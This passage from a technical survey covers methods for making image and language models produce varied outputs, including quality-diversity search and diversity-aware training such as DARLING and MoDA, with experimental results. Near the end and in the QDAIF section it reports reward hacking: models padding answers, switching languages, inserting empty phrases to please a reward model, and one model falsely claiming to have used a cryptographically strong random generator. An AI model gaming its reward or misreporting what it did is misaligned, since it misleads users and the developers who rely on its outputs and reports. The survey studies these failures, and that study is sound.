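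Recent experiments also support the first of Ding and colleagues' reasons for wanting variety, that it keeps a search from getting stuck. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight one another in the game Core War. When the researchers merged all the cells into one, so that only the best program survived, the search produced significantly weaker programs. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) compares two searches through the same space of behaviours. The one that kept an archive found a higher best score than the one that only tried to maximise the score, which had settled too early on a solution that small changes could not improve.

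The benefit depends on the diversity measures. If a search through a maze uses the robot's final position as its measure, finding new positions eventually leads to the exit. But people often want kinds of variety that are unrelated to quality. Pugh and colleagues give the example of simulated creatures with different numbers of legs, where trying different numbers does not in itself produce better walking. They found that on hard problems an unsuitable measure can prevent a search from finding the best solutions, and that using several measures at once helps. People's similarity judgements show which differences people notice, but those differences may not be the ones that help a search make progress.

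### Measures learned without judges

MAP-Elites needs diversity measures before it can start. Experts can define them by hand, but *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a paper on searching for new sounds, notes that hand-defined measures may miss important relationships. Researchers therefore looked for ways to learn measures from the solutions themselves.

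The main method of this kind is AURORA, which Cully (2019) introduced in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*. It records sensor data from a robot's behaviours, trains a model to compress each recording into a few numbers, and uses those numbers as the diversity measures. The model can be principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of the data that vary most, or an autoencoder, a neural network that passes the data through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. In Cully's two experiments, AURORA found behaviours similar to those found with hand-made measures.

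Compression keeps whatever varies most in the data, whether or not anyone cares about it. In a set of pictures of doctors, the rooms may vary more than the doctors do. Ding and colleagues add that these measures describe how the current solutions vary, which may differ from the kind of variation that leads to new and better ones.

### Updating the measures during the search

Ding and colleagues call their own method QDHF, after the title of their paper. It runs MAP-Elites with measures fitted to similarity judgements, in this order:

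1. Create random solutions, ask which are alike, and fit the diversity measures to the answers.
2. Place the solutions in the archive according to these measures and run MAP-Elites.
3. At each of the three later updates, adjust the measures to fit the old and new judgements together, rebuild the archive, and continue the search.
4. After the last update, halfway through, finish the search with fixed measures.

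Rebuilding the archive can lose solutions. If two jokes were in different cells under the old measures but share a cell under the new ones, only the better joke stays. The QD score can therefore fall during an update, although it never falls between updates.

Ding and colleagues call the variant with a fixed map QDHF-Base. It is closer to ordinary RLHF, which also finishes fitting its predictor before optimisation starts.

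### Robots with simulated judges

The first two tests used the simulated robot arm and the maze, where the true diversity measures are known, and a program replaced the judges. The measures were the coordinates of the arm's tip and of the maze robot's final position. An arm setting had higher quality when its joint angles were more alike. In the maze, the solutions were small neural networks that steered the robot.

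After each run, Ding and colleagues sorted the solutions into a separate grid based on the true measures and computed the QD score on a scale of 0 to 100. They scored all solutions found during the search and, separately, only those left in the final archive. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the arm and 10 for the maze. The last row shows the best result from four versions of AURORA in each column.

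| Diversity measures | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True measures | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

On the arm, QDHF found nearly as much as the search with the true measures, and far more than either alternative. The search with the true measures filled 79.5% of the cells, which was probably close to the maximum. The arm's tip can only reach points within a circle, and a circle fills about 79% of the square around it. If the grid was such a square, nearly all the remaining cells were out of reach.

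The maze results are much weaker evidence for human judgements. QDHF found almost as much as the search with the true measures, but its final archive scored only about half as high. The learned map had put different places into the same cell, so the search discarded good solutions after finding them. A user receives only the final archive, and recovering the discarded solutions would require saving all of the roughly 200,000 networks that the search tried and sorting them by the true measures. Nobody has such measures for jokes.

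AURORA also came within two points of QDHF in the maze without using any judgements, and the scores of both methods varied by about two points between runs. In the final archives, QDHF had no advantage in QD score, although it covered more of the maze than QDHF-Base did (27.2% against 24.4%). This is probably because the data already consisted of the robot's positions. Ding and colleagues found that both methods had learned a rotated version of the maze, but QDHF represented its distances more accurately. Similarity judgements should help most when the largest differences in the data, unlike those in the maze, are not the ones people care about.

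Wang, Xue and colleagues ran a harder test with their four walking robots. With measures fitted using Ding and colleagues' loss, the search reached 29% to 53% of the QD score it reached with the true measures. With Wang, Xue and colleagues' own loss, it reached 33% to 50%. On the humanoid robot, measures from an autoencoder gave a higher score than those fitted using Ding and colleagues' loss, even though the autoencoder had used no judgements. Wang, Xue and colleagues fitted all the measures once, before the search, so regular updates might have narrowed these gaps. But their results suggest that the score on the arm was near-perfect in large part because the right measures were easy to learn there.

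### Pictures with human users

The third test was on pictures, for which there are no true measures. Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random numbers into a picture matching a text prompt. The search varied these numbers and stored the pictures in an archive of 400 cells. Quality was the CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches its prompt. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, the model trained on people's judgements of pictures.

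The baseline generated pictures from random starting numbers and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. Over 100 prompts that each described a single subject, the average DreamSim distance between two pictures in a set was 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for the baseline. The CLIP scores were similar, at 68.5 and 67.6. A second baseline picked starting numbers that were far apart, but this did little to make the pictures differ, with an average distance of 0.412.

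Ding and colleagues give the standard deviation of the first baseline's distances as 0.98. This looks like a misprint for 0.098, since the figure is 0.102 for the second baseline and 0.088 for the first baseline on another set of prompts. They also say that each method generated 2,000 pictures, but the settings they report for QDHF, 200 rounds of five pictures, would produce only 1,000. If the baseline had twice as many pictures to choose from, its CLIP scores should have benefited.

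Because DreamSim had also guided the search, the stronger evidence comes from people who compared the sets without knowing which method had made them. Fifty people judged each prompt, looking at 16 pictures from each method:

| Question | QDHF | Baseline | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

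People were paid one cent per comparison, so they had little reason to look closely. But random answers would have made the two methods look more alike, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in quality could also have affected the diversity ratings. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people gave one method's stories a lower diversity score, relative to the other methods, than an automatic measure did, possibly because the stories were poor. The similar CLIP scores make a large effect of this kind less likely here, although CLIP doesn't measure everything that people like in a picture.

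The way Ding and colleagues chose the 16 pictures is a more serious problem. They sampled evenly from across the archive for QDHF but took the pictures with the highest CLIP scores for the baseline, so part of the difference that people saw may come from the selection rather than the search. A fairer baseline would sort the random pictures into the same kind of archive and sample evenly from that.

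For some prompts, people did not prefer the more diverse set. When the prompt was an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found the QDHF set more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline. Ding and colleagues report that some users prefer less varied pictures that focus more on the subject.

Variety can also help an image generator follow its prompt. When asked for a brown car and a red clock, Stable Diffusion often makes the car red as well. On 100 prompts that each described two objects, people judged the QDHF set to match the prompt more accurately in 52.8% of comparisons and the baseline set in 40.6%. A wider range of pictures gives a better chance that some have the right colours, just as more varied attempts at a hard mathematics problem give a better chance that one is correct.

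### A language model as judge

Similarity questions are useful when people can see differences but can't name them. When a user can name them, a language model can place outputs on the grid directly. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) use language models for every part of MAP-Elites that requires judgement, and call the method QDAIF. Zhang, Clune and Lehman worked on both QDAIF and QDHF.

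One task searched for short stories about a spy and a politician, ranging from romance to horror. A language model received a few stored stories as examples and wrote another like them. A second model judged whether the text was a good story about a spy and a politician, and the probability it gave to "yes" determined the quality score. The probabilities it gave to the two genres sorted the story into one of 20 cells between romance and horror. Other tasks searched for stories with happy or tragic endings, or for positive and negative opinions about eating vegetables.

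Each method generated 2,000 texts per run. QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than all the baselines, including a search that kept only the 100 best texts regardless of kind. But a language model supplied both the quality scores and the positions, so Bradley and colleagues also had people judge some of the texts. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one of two kinds or to a neutral category. A human QD score combined the average ratings for all the categories that people found in a set.

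| Method | Human QD score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same three examples every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |

By human judgement, QDAIF did no better than repeatedly giving a model the same three hand-written examples, since a difference of 0.005 is not meaningful with 15 texts per method. The judges were co-authors and colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced each text. The simple method did well partly because people had chosen examples of different kinds for it. Bradley and colleagues also sorted the simple method's 2,000 texts into the same grid cells as QDAIF's and took texts from different parts of the grid. The picture experiments lacked a comparison like this one, in which generating many outputs and sorting them did about as well as searching.

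The language model was fairly good at classifying outputs by kind. It agreed with an individual person 73% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. When both people gave the same label, the model agreed with them 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when that label wasn't neutral.

It was less reliable as a judge of quality. Its scores generally rose with people's ratings, but among texts that it scored above 0.995, a higher score no longer meant a better text. The search had probably found phrasings that the model rated more highly than people did. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), an earlier account of the same project, gives an example in which a film review's quality score depended on how close its embedding was to that of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". One of the winning reviews read, in full, "This is review for the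 movie Die Hard." QD methods are as exposed to this problem as RLHF, because they also search for whatever the quality score rewards, in every cell.

Bradley and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write and judge poems in five forms and five tones, which made 25 cells. With ratings from 1 to 10, the highest possible QD score was 250. After 200 poems, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 99 for rewriting the same poem each time and 76 for just asking for poems. But QDAIF left some cells empty, including those for limericks. Telling the model which form and tone to write in filled the archive better. Asking directly for new poems in randomly chosen forms and tones worked equally well, though it did worse with an older version of GPT-4.

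This result fits Mouret and Clune's remark about stepping directly from cell to cell. A capable language model can take that step when the cells have names, so a search adds little. The case for a search is strongest when the differences have no names, but QDAIF cannot handle such differences because someone has to write down its axes.

Naming an axis can also cause a search to miss other differences. When Bradley and colleagues asked for stories ranging from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. The search did not reward variation in anything else, such as whether a story was in the first or third person.

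### Searches with other learned measures

Most later searches for varied text and pictures have used embeddings or AI judges to measure difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, store a text in each cell together with about 32,000 numbers that they feed to the language model ahead of the request. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes without changing the model. Their measures for creative writing combine a sentence embedding with automatic scores for sentiment, formality and readability. Across writing and programming tasks, their method covered 46.4% more of the grid than QDAIF and had a 41.4% higher QD score. These figures don't show that readers would find the texts more different.

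For pictures, AI judges have worked less well than embeddings. Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve to Inspire*, tried QDAIF with a model that takes images as input, but it could not place pictures in the grid consistently or identify which were really new. They therefore dropped the grid and scored each picture's novelty as the average distance between its CLIP embedding and those of its nearest neighbours. A new picture replaces the least novel one in the pool if its score is higher.

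The resulting sets had a Vendi score of 3.60, compared with 1.80 for QDAIF. Image embeddings were used both to guide this search and to calculate the Vendi score, but the sets also scored higher on a separate measure of visual difference, by 0.80 to 0.51. The method has no quality score, and about one picture in a hundred strayed from the original prompt. Much of the variety came from human-written instructions for changing the prompts, such as adjusting the lighting or composition. Without these instructions, the Vendi score fell to 2.61.

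Removing the grid also avoids the difficulty of representing many kinds of difference on two axes. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a new strategy for a game competes only with the most similar strategy in the archive, as measured by an embedding. If the two are too similar, only the better one stays. Four kinds of joke that are equally different from one another can then all stay in the archive, even though no flat map can place them all at equal distances. The study suggests that the embedding could also be learned during the search, and people's similarity judgements could be used to train it.

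However, an archive can grow without spreading out. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model compares each new idea for a recommendation with the most similar stored ideas and decides whether it is new enough to keep. After about 100 evaluations, the archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries hardly changed. The study attributes this to new entries being distinct ideas within a range that the archive already covered. The model may also have accepted some near-copies. People would need to judge which ideas are the same to decide between these explanations.

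Robotics researchers are also trying to avoid designing measures by hand. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns them without labels, as AURORA does. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) generates many combinations of a success test, a quality score and a diversity measure instead of asking an expert for one.

None of these later methods fits its measures to human judgements of similarity. The best evidence for doing so is still Ding and colleagues' picture experiment, which used human judgements only indirectly, through DreamSim. Asking people directly during a search would also be slow and expensive, because each new prompt needs its own search and archive.

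The search also leaves the generator unchanged. Even after it finds good pictures of bears in rivers, forests and mountains, the next person who asks Stable Diffusion for a bear gets the same narrow range as before. The variety exists only in the archive unless developers use the archive to change the model's weights.

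## Training a language model to give varied answers

Developers can build variety into the model itself by changing the penalty, the reward, the pairs of responses used in training, or the instructions placed before the user's request. Most of these methods also need a way to tell whether two answers differ. They usually use embeddings or the model's own probabilities, but DARLING uses a measure learned from people's judgements.

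### Splitting the penalty

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's bonus for spread a weight of its own, $\alpha$, and keep $\beta$ for the bonus for text that is likely under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

With $\alpha = \beta$ this is the ordinary objective. In general, the best policy is

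$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose 80% of judges prefer joke A to joke B, and the reference model is equally likely to tell either. The trained model's odds in favour of A are $4^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$ the model tells the jokes 80/20, matching the judges. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the split is 94/6, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is about 99.9/0.1. Splitting the penalty therefore preserves little variety unless the developer also chooses a fairly large $\alpha$.

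The exponent $\beta/\alpha$ also changes the odds between equally good answers, which no choice of $\beta$ can do in ordinary training. If the reference model tells one joke 90% of the time and an equally good one 10% of the time, the odds are 9:1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, training reduces them to $9^{0.1}:1$, or about 1.25:1, so the model tells the jokes roughly 55% and 45% of the time.

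The same flattening makes bad text more likely. If a garbled joke is a million times less likely than a clean one under the reference model, an exponent of 0.1 makes it only four times less likely. The reward must then keep out garbled text almost by itself, which helps to explain why quality falls when $\alpha$ is large.

Slocum and colleagues call $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature, because it flattens the probabilities of whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so the risk of a bad token accumulates over a response. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsense token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one in a 200-token story goes from 18% to 87%. When they asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name. At an ordinary temperature of 1.4, its stories were more varied but contained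 many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with a global temperature of 2 gave a similar gain in variety with much less damage.

For a wider test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the HH-RLHF preferences and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They used embeddings and a language model to score variety, then plotted three measures of quality against three of variety, for nine comparisons in all. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature sampling in all nine, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six.

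In mathematics, the method helped only on hard problems, and only when the model could make many attempts. On the hardest school problems, it solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best because its most likely answer was usually right.

Developers can also use a different divergence as the penalty, as Li et al. propose for verifiable rewards. Neither change accounts for similarity between jokes, so rewordings of one pun still count as separate responses.

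### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) leaves the penalty alone and changes the rewards of good answers. For each group of sampled responses, GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good. Among the good responses they pick an anchor $z$, the one most likely under the reference model. Every good response $y$ then gets the reward

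$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while responses below the threshold keep their own. At the optimum, all good responses are equally likely.

In an example with a threshold of 0.75 and $\beta = 0.1$, joke A has a reward of 0.8, joke B has a reward of 0.9, and the reference model produces A nine times as often as B. Ordinary training would still make A about 3.3 times as likely as B. Under MARA, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8, while B's reward becomes $0.8 + 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.02, which makes the two jokes equally likely.

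MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold. A third joke that is as common as A and has a reward of 1.0 would also get 0.8, so the threshold determines how much quality the developer gives up. For reward models without a fixed range, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards.

The formula also favours long answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5, a good answer that is 200 tokens longer gets an extra reward of $100\beta$. That is 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$ but 10 at $\beta = 0.1$.

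GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models, on tasks with and without verifiable rewards, and in a model that designs molecules. MARA adds two lines of code to a standard training program and does not require a measure of how different two answers are. It also needs no rule for recognising when two outcomes are the same, unlike the method Sinha and colleagues tested, which divides rewards by frequency. However, MARA treats rewordings as separate answers.

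### Choosing different training pairs

Developers who use DPO can get more variety by changing which responses they compare. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called DivPO. A reward model scores many responses to the same prompt. DivPO then chooses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses and rejects the most usual of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary training would pair the best response with the worst.

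A setting $\rho$ determines the size of the pools. Suppose the rewards of a set of jokes run from 0.1 to 0.9. With $\rho = 25\%$, the top pool contains jokes with rewards of at least 0.7, and the bottom pool those with at most 0.3. DivPO may then choose an unusual joke at 0.7 over a familiar one at 0.9, and reject an overused joke at 0.3 instead of the worst one. With $\rho = 0$, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

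Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of deciding what is unusual: low probability under the model, rare words, and a language model's judgement. None of them uses people's judgements of how different the answers are.

In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. They generated 10,000 people from each trained model and counted what share of the names, cities and occupations were unique:

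| Training | Unique, averaged over the three | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO with new pairs at every step | 8.5% | nearly 100% |
| DivPO with new pairs at every step, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The comparison with the untrained model probably understates the gain, because Lanchantin and colleagues counted unique entries only among valid outputs, and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. The task also suits the method unusually well, because any valid person earns the full reward and a different name is clearly a different answer.

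The reported 74.6% increase in story diversity compares DivPO with DPO on lists of five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists also scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times, and 16 from DivPO contained 58. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model turn such lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on lists from the same DivPO setting had only 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's lists. The number of unique words also depends on wording, so the plots may have varied by more or less than that.

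### Rewarding differences that people recognise

DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, is the method closest to Ding and colleagues' proposal, because people's judgements define what counts as different. Li and colleagues sample a group of responses to each prompt and multiply the quality of each by the share of the others that differ from it, according to their classifier trained on the NoveltyBench labels:

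$$r_{\mathrm{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $d$ is 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for a pair that does not. (The formula Li and colleagues print for the classifier reads the other way round, but their worked example counts differences.)

Take the four jokes about programming again, and suppose the reward model prefers the two about bugs. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the group's average, which is 0.8 for quality alone and 0.65 for DARLING's reward:

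| Joke | Quality | Share that differ | DARLING reward | Against the average, quality only | Against the average, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Same bug joke, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Fourth joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

Ordinary training would reinforce the two bug jokes and suppress the others. DARLING reinforces the weaker but distinct jokes.

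A kind of joke gets a higher reward as it becomes rarer, so the push stops before the bug joke disappears. In a large group with only two kinds, of quality 0.9 and 0.7, the rewards are equal when the better kind makes up a share $s$ for which $0.9(1-s) = 0.7s$, a split of about 56/44. DARLING's reward thus counteracts the feedback that makes common answers more common in ordinary training.

Multiplying quality by diversity protects quality better when the model already produces several good kinds of response. If seven of eight responses are the same joke with a quality of 0.9, each earns 0.9/7, or about 0.13, and any different joke with a quality above 0.13 gets reinforced. But if the model tells five kinds of joke equally often, all with a quality of 0.9, each joke earns about 0.72, and a kind with a quality below that becomes less likely. This assumes scores are positive. If they are negative,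 a small diversity factor brings the reward closer to zero, so duplicates of a bad answer would earn a higher reward than a distinct bad answer.

For the main test, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, using eight responses per prompt and a reward model to score quality. They measured the number of different answers with NoveltyBench and the win rate with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is adjusted for response length.

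| Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO with higher rewards for unlikely responses | 3.53 | 45.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Ordinary training removed more than half of the different answers. DARLING kept them all and had the highest win rate. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.3-70B, which gave 2.95 different answers with a win rate of 44.6% before training, 2.31 with a win rate of 73.3% after GRPO, and 4.26 with a win rate of 80.4% after DARLING.

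Part of DARLING's gain in quality came from omitting a step in GRPO, which normally divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight jokes score between 0.70 and 0.71, this division makes differences that may be noise affect training as much as large differences would. When Li and colleagues also removed the division from ordinary GRPO, the win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, so the diversity reward accounts for less than half of the improvement. The gain in variety depended on both the diversity reward and the removal of the division. Ordinary GRPO without the division gave only 2.28 different answers, and the diversity reward with the division gave only 3.35.

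NoveltyBench's count of different answers is not an independent test of DARLING, because both use classifiers trained on the same human labels. Any mistake the two classifiers share would raise both the reward in training and the score afterwards. Such mistakes are possible, since DARLING's classifier matched human judgements on only 78 of 100 pairs not used in training. Language models judged the quality of the answers, and no test had readers compare the finished sets.

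Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a count of four-word runs that appear in no other response. The win rate hardly changed, at 53.8%, but the number of different answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. Rewarding new wording produced much less variety in meaning than rewarding with the classifier, at least as people's labels define it.

For mathematics, the classifier learned from a language model's labels, rather than human judgements, of whether two solutions used different strategies. Success can be measured against an answer key, which is an advantage of this test. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 26.9% at the first attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems, so one problem moves their scores by more than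 three points. But DARLING also improved a 14-billion-parameter model on both measures, with a larger gain of 10.2 points at 128 attempts.

### Rewards from embeddings, and numbered roles

Embeddings can be used to measure how much responses differ without any labels. DQO, which *Forty Shades of Blue* describes among earlier methods, uses a determinant to reward a group of responses. For three jokes, the cosines between their embeddings form a square table with ones on the diagonal. The determinant of this table is 1 if all the jokes are at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. It is 0.216 if every pair has a cosine of 0.7, but falls to 0.049 if one pair are near-copies with a cosine of 0.95 and the other cosines stay at 0.7. A near-copy therefore lowers the determinant even when the rest of the group is varied.

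DQO gives the same diversity reward to every response in the group, so the two near-copies get as much credit as the joke that differs from them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel out an equal bonus, so training with this kind of reward has to compare one group with another.

Curiosity rewards compare a response with what the policy produced earlier in training. A separate network learns to predict some feature of the policy's outputs, and the policy receives a bonus when the prediction is poor. The bonus for an output shrinks as the network gets better at predicting it. This encourages exploration, but a response can be hard to predict without being different in a way that people care about. Random nonsense, for example, can remain hard to predict for a long time.

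*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), which combines an embedding reward with instructions that switch variety on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, once under each instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so any specialisation has to come from training. Users can leave the role out to get one answer, or run the prompt under each role to get several.

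The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = q_i + 100\, g_i\, d_i + \text{penalties}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

where $q_i$ is a quality bonus with an upper limit, $e_i$ is the embedding of the response, and the penalties are zero or negative. The distance counts only the nearest other response. In a group of six with one pair of identical jokes, each of the pair still differs from four of the other five, so DARLING would give it a diversity of 0.8. MoDA gives it zero.

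The quality gate $g_i$ is 1 if the response reaches a minimum score for that prompt and 0 otherwise. To set the minimum, the method scores five responses from the original model, then adds a fraction of the gap between the average and best scores to the worst score. For example, if the worst score is 4, the average is 6 and the best is 9, a fraction of one half gives a minimum of 5.5. This allows for prompts on which the original model does badly, but a response can pass with a score below the original model's average.

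On open-ended prompts not used in training, MoDA raised the mean embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.132 to 0.482, while DivPO raised it to 0.274. With no role assigned, the MoDA-trained model averaged 73.2% on seven general tests, compared with 62.9% before training and 66.2% for DivPO. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA-trained model gave 40 different shades, 122% more than before training.

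The distance between answers rose partly because the training rewarded it. A separate classifier, trained on a language model's judgments of whether one answer implies another, scored the difference between answers at 0.400 before the diversity training and 0.472 after it. On the task of proposing a scientific paper from earlier work, the embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

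The same comparison included DARLING, retrained on Qwen3-8B. It reached a distance of about 0.2, and its general scores were no better than the original model's. These results are much weaker than Li and colleagues' results on Llama, but the two studies used different models, training settings and measures of variety, so neither shows which method is better.

Shorter training runs with parts of MoDA removed show what the roles contribute:

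| Version | Embedding distance | General tests, no role | General tests, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles in the prompt, no training | 0.145 | 62.9% | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| All rewards, one role | 0.239 | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| All rewards, six roles | 0.257 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

Numbering the roles adds little variety by itself. Even after training, one role gives nearly as much variety as six, so most of the gain seems to come from the gated reward. The roles are probably most useful for switching between single and varied answers.

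### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A program can then pick one at random according to the stated probabilities, or show all five.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that typicality bias favours the best-known joke when a model is asked for one joke, but favours a set of different jokes when it is asked for a range. The method also fits the finding that models can describe a distribution they cannot sample from, since the model writes the distribution and a program samples from it. However, the probabilities the model writes are text and need not match the ones it computes for its tokens.

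Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that, in creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, as measured with embeddings. The method needs no training, works on models whose weights are not public, and can be combined with methods that change the model. But each request produces several times as much text, and the method can draw only on answers the model still produces when asked.

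Other prompts have had mixed results. With String Seed of Thought, a model first writes a random string and then uses it as a source of variation. In tests reported in *Forty Shades of Blue*, this raised the embedding distance on open-ended prompts only from 0.136 to 0.178, and the model's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46. The paper also describes training a model by rewarding it for putting several different answers into one response.

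### How models game a diversity reward

A response can differ from the rest of its group by being in another language, being longer, or ignoring the prompt, and even a perfect measure of difference would reward these differences. The version of MoDA trained on the diversity reward alone reached a distance of 0.993 between its answers, but with roles it got only 10.7% right on the general tests.

Rewards for varied wording are especially easy to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for the number of new four-word sequences in its mathematics answers, it learned to add text after its final answer. In one case, it solved a geometry problem and then wrote about which parts had been hard and what it had learned. In others, it switched languages. None of this helped with the mathematics, and the model solved 22.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO.

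Adding a diversity reward to a quality reward does little to prevent bad answers, because an answer that is different enough can make up for any loss of quality. When *Forty Shades of Blue* added the two, a diversity weight of 1 increased variety only slightly, and a weight of 10 reduced accuracy with roles to 5.7%. Multiplying the rewards, as DARLING does, reduces the credit for a bad answer, and MoDA's gate removes it completely. Li and colleagues found that adding worked almost as well as multiplying once both rewards were on the same scale, so the risk comes mainly from the weights.

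A gate depends on the accuracy of its quality score. MoDA's reward model favoured long answers, and a GLM model learned to begin with empty phrases such as "As a model...". Removing these phrases afterwards raised its quality score by 20%. Penalties can counter tricks that someone has already noticed, and MoDA subtracts points from answers that exceed 512 tokens, use the wrong language or mention the role. The language penalty had to be at least a hundred times as large for the GLM model as for the others.

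Some weak variety passes all of these checks. Asked for one well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The MoDA model named six different books under its six roles: *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Night Fire*. However, four of the six titles contain "night", and some are doubtful answers to the question.

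DARLING's classifier also rewarded differences that a user might not want. Someone shopping for a wallet asked for a single store and no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. When asked to pick a number, the same model falsely claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. Developers need people to read the outputs during training to find such problems, because neither the reward model nor the classifier flagged them.

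### Choosing a method

| Method | What it changes | What decides that answers differ | Human judgements of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Penalty | Nothing; it spreads probability over responses | No |
| MARA | Reward | Probability under the reference model | No |
| DivPO | Training pairs | Probability, word frequency or a language model | No |
| DARLING | Reward | A trained classifier | Yes for general requests, no for mathematics |
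| DQO | Reward | Embeddings | No |
| MoDA | Reward and instructions | Embeddings | No |
| Verbalized Sampling | Prompt | The model that writes the list | No |

Verbalized Sampling is worth trying first because it takes little effort and shows whether the model can still produce the missing answers. If it can, and only some users want variety, a prompt may be enough. If the default answers have to vary, as with pictures of doctors or story ideas for a thousand writers, the developer has to change the model or put the request for variety into its standing instructions.

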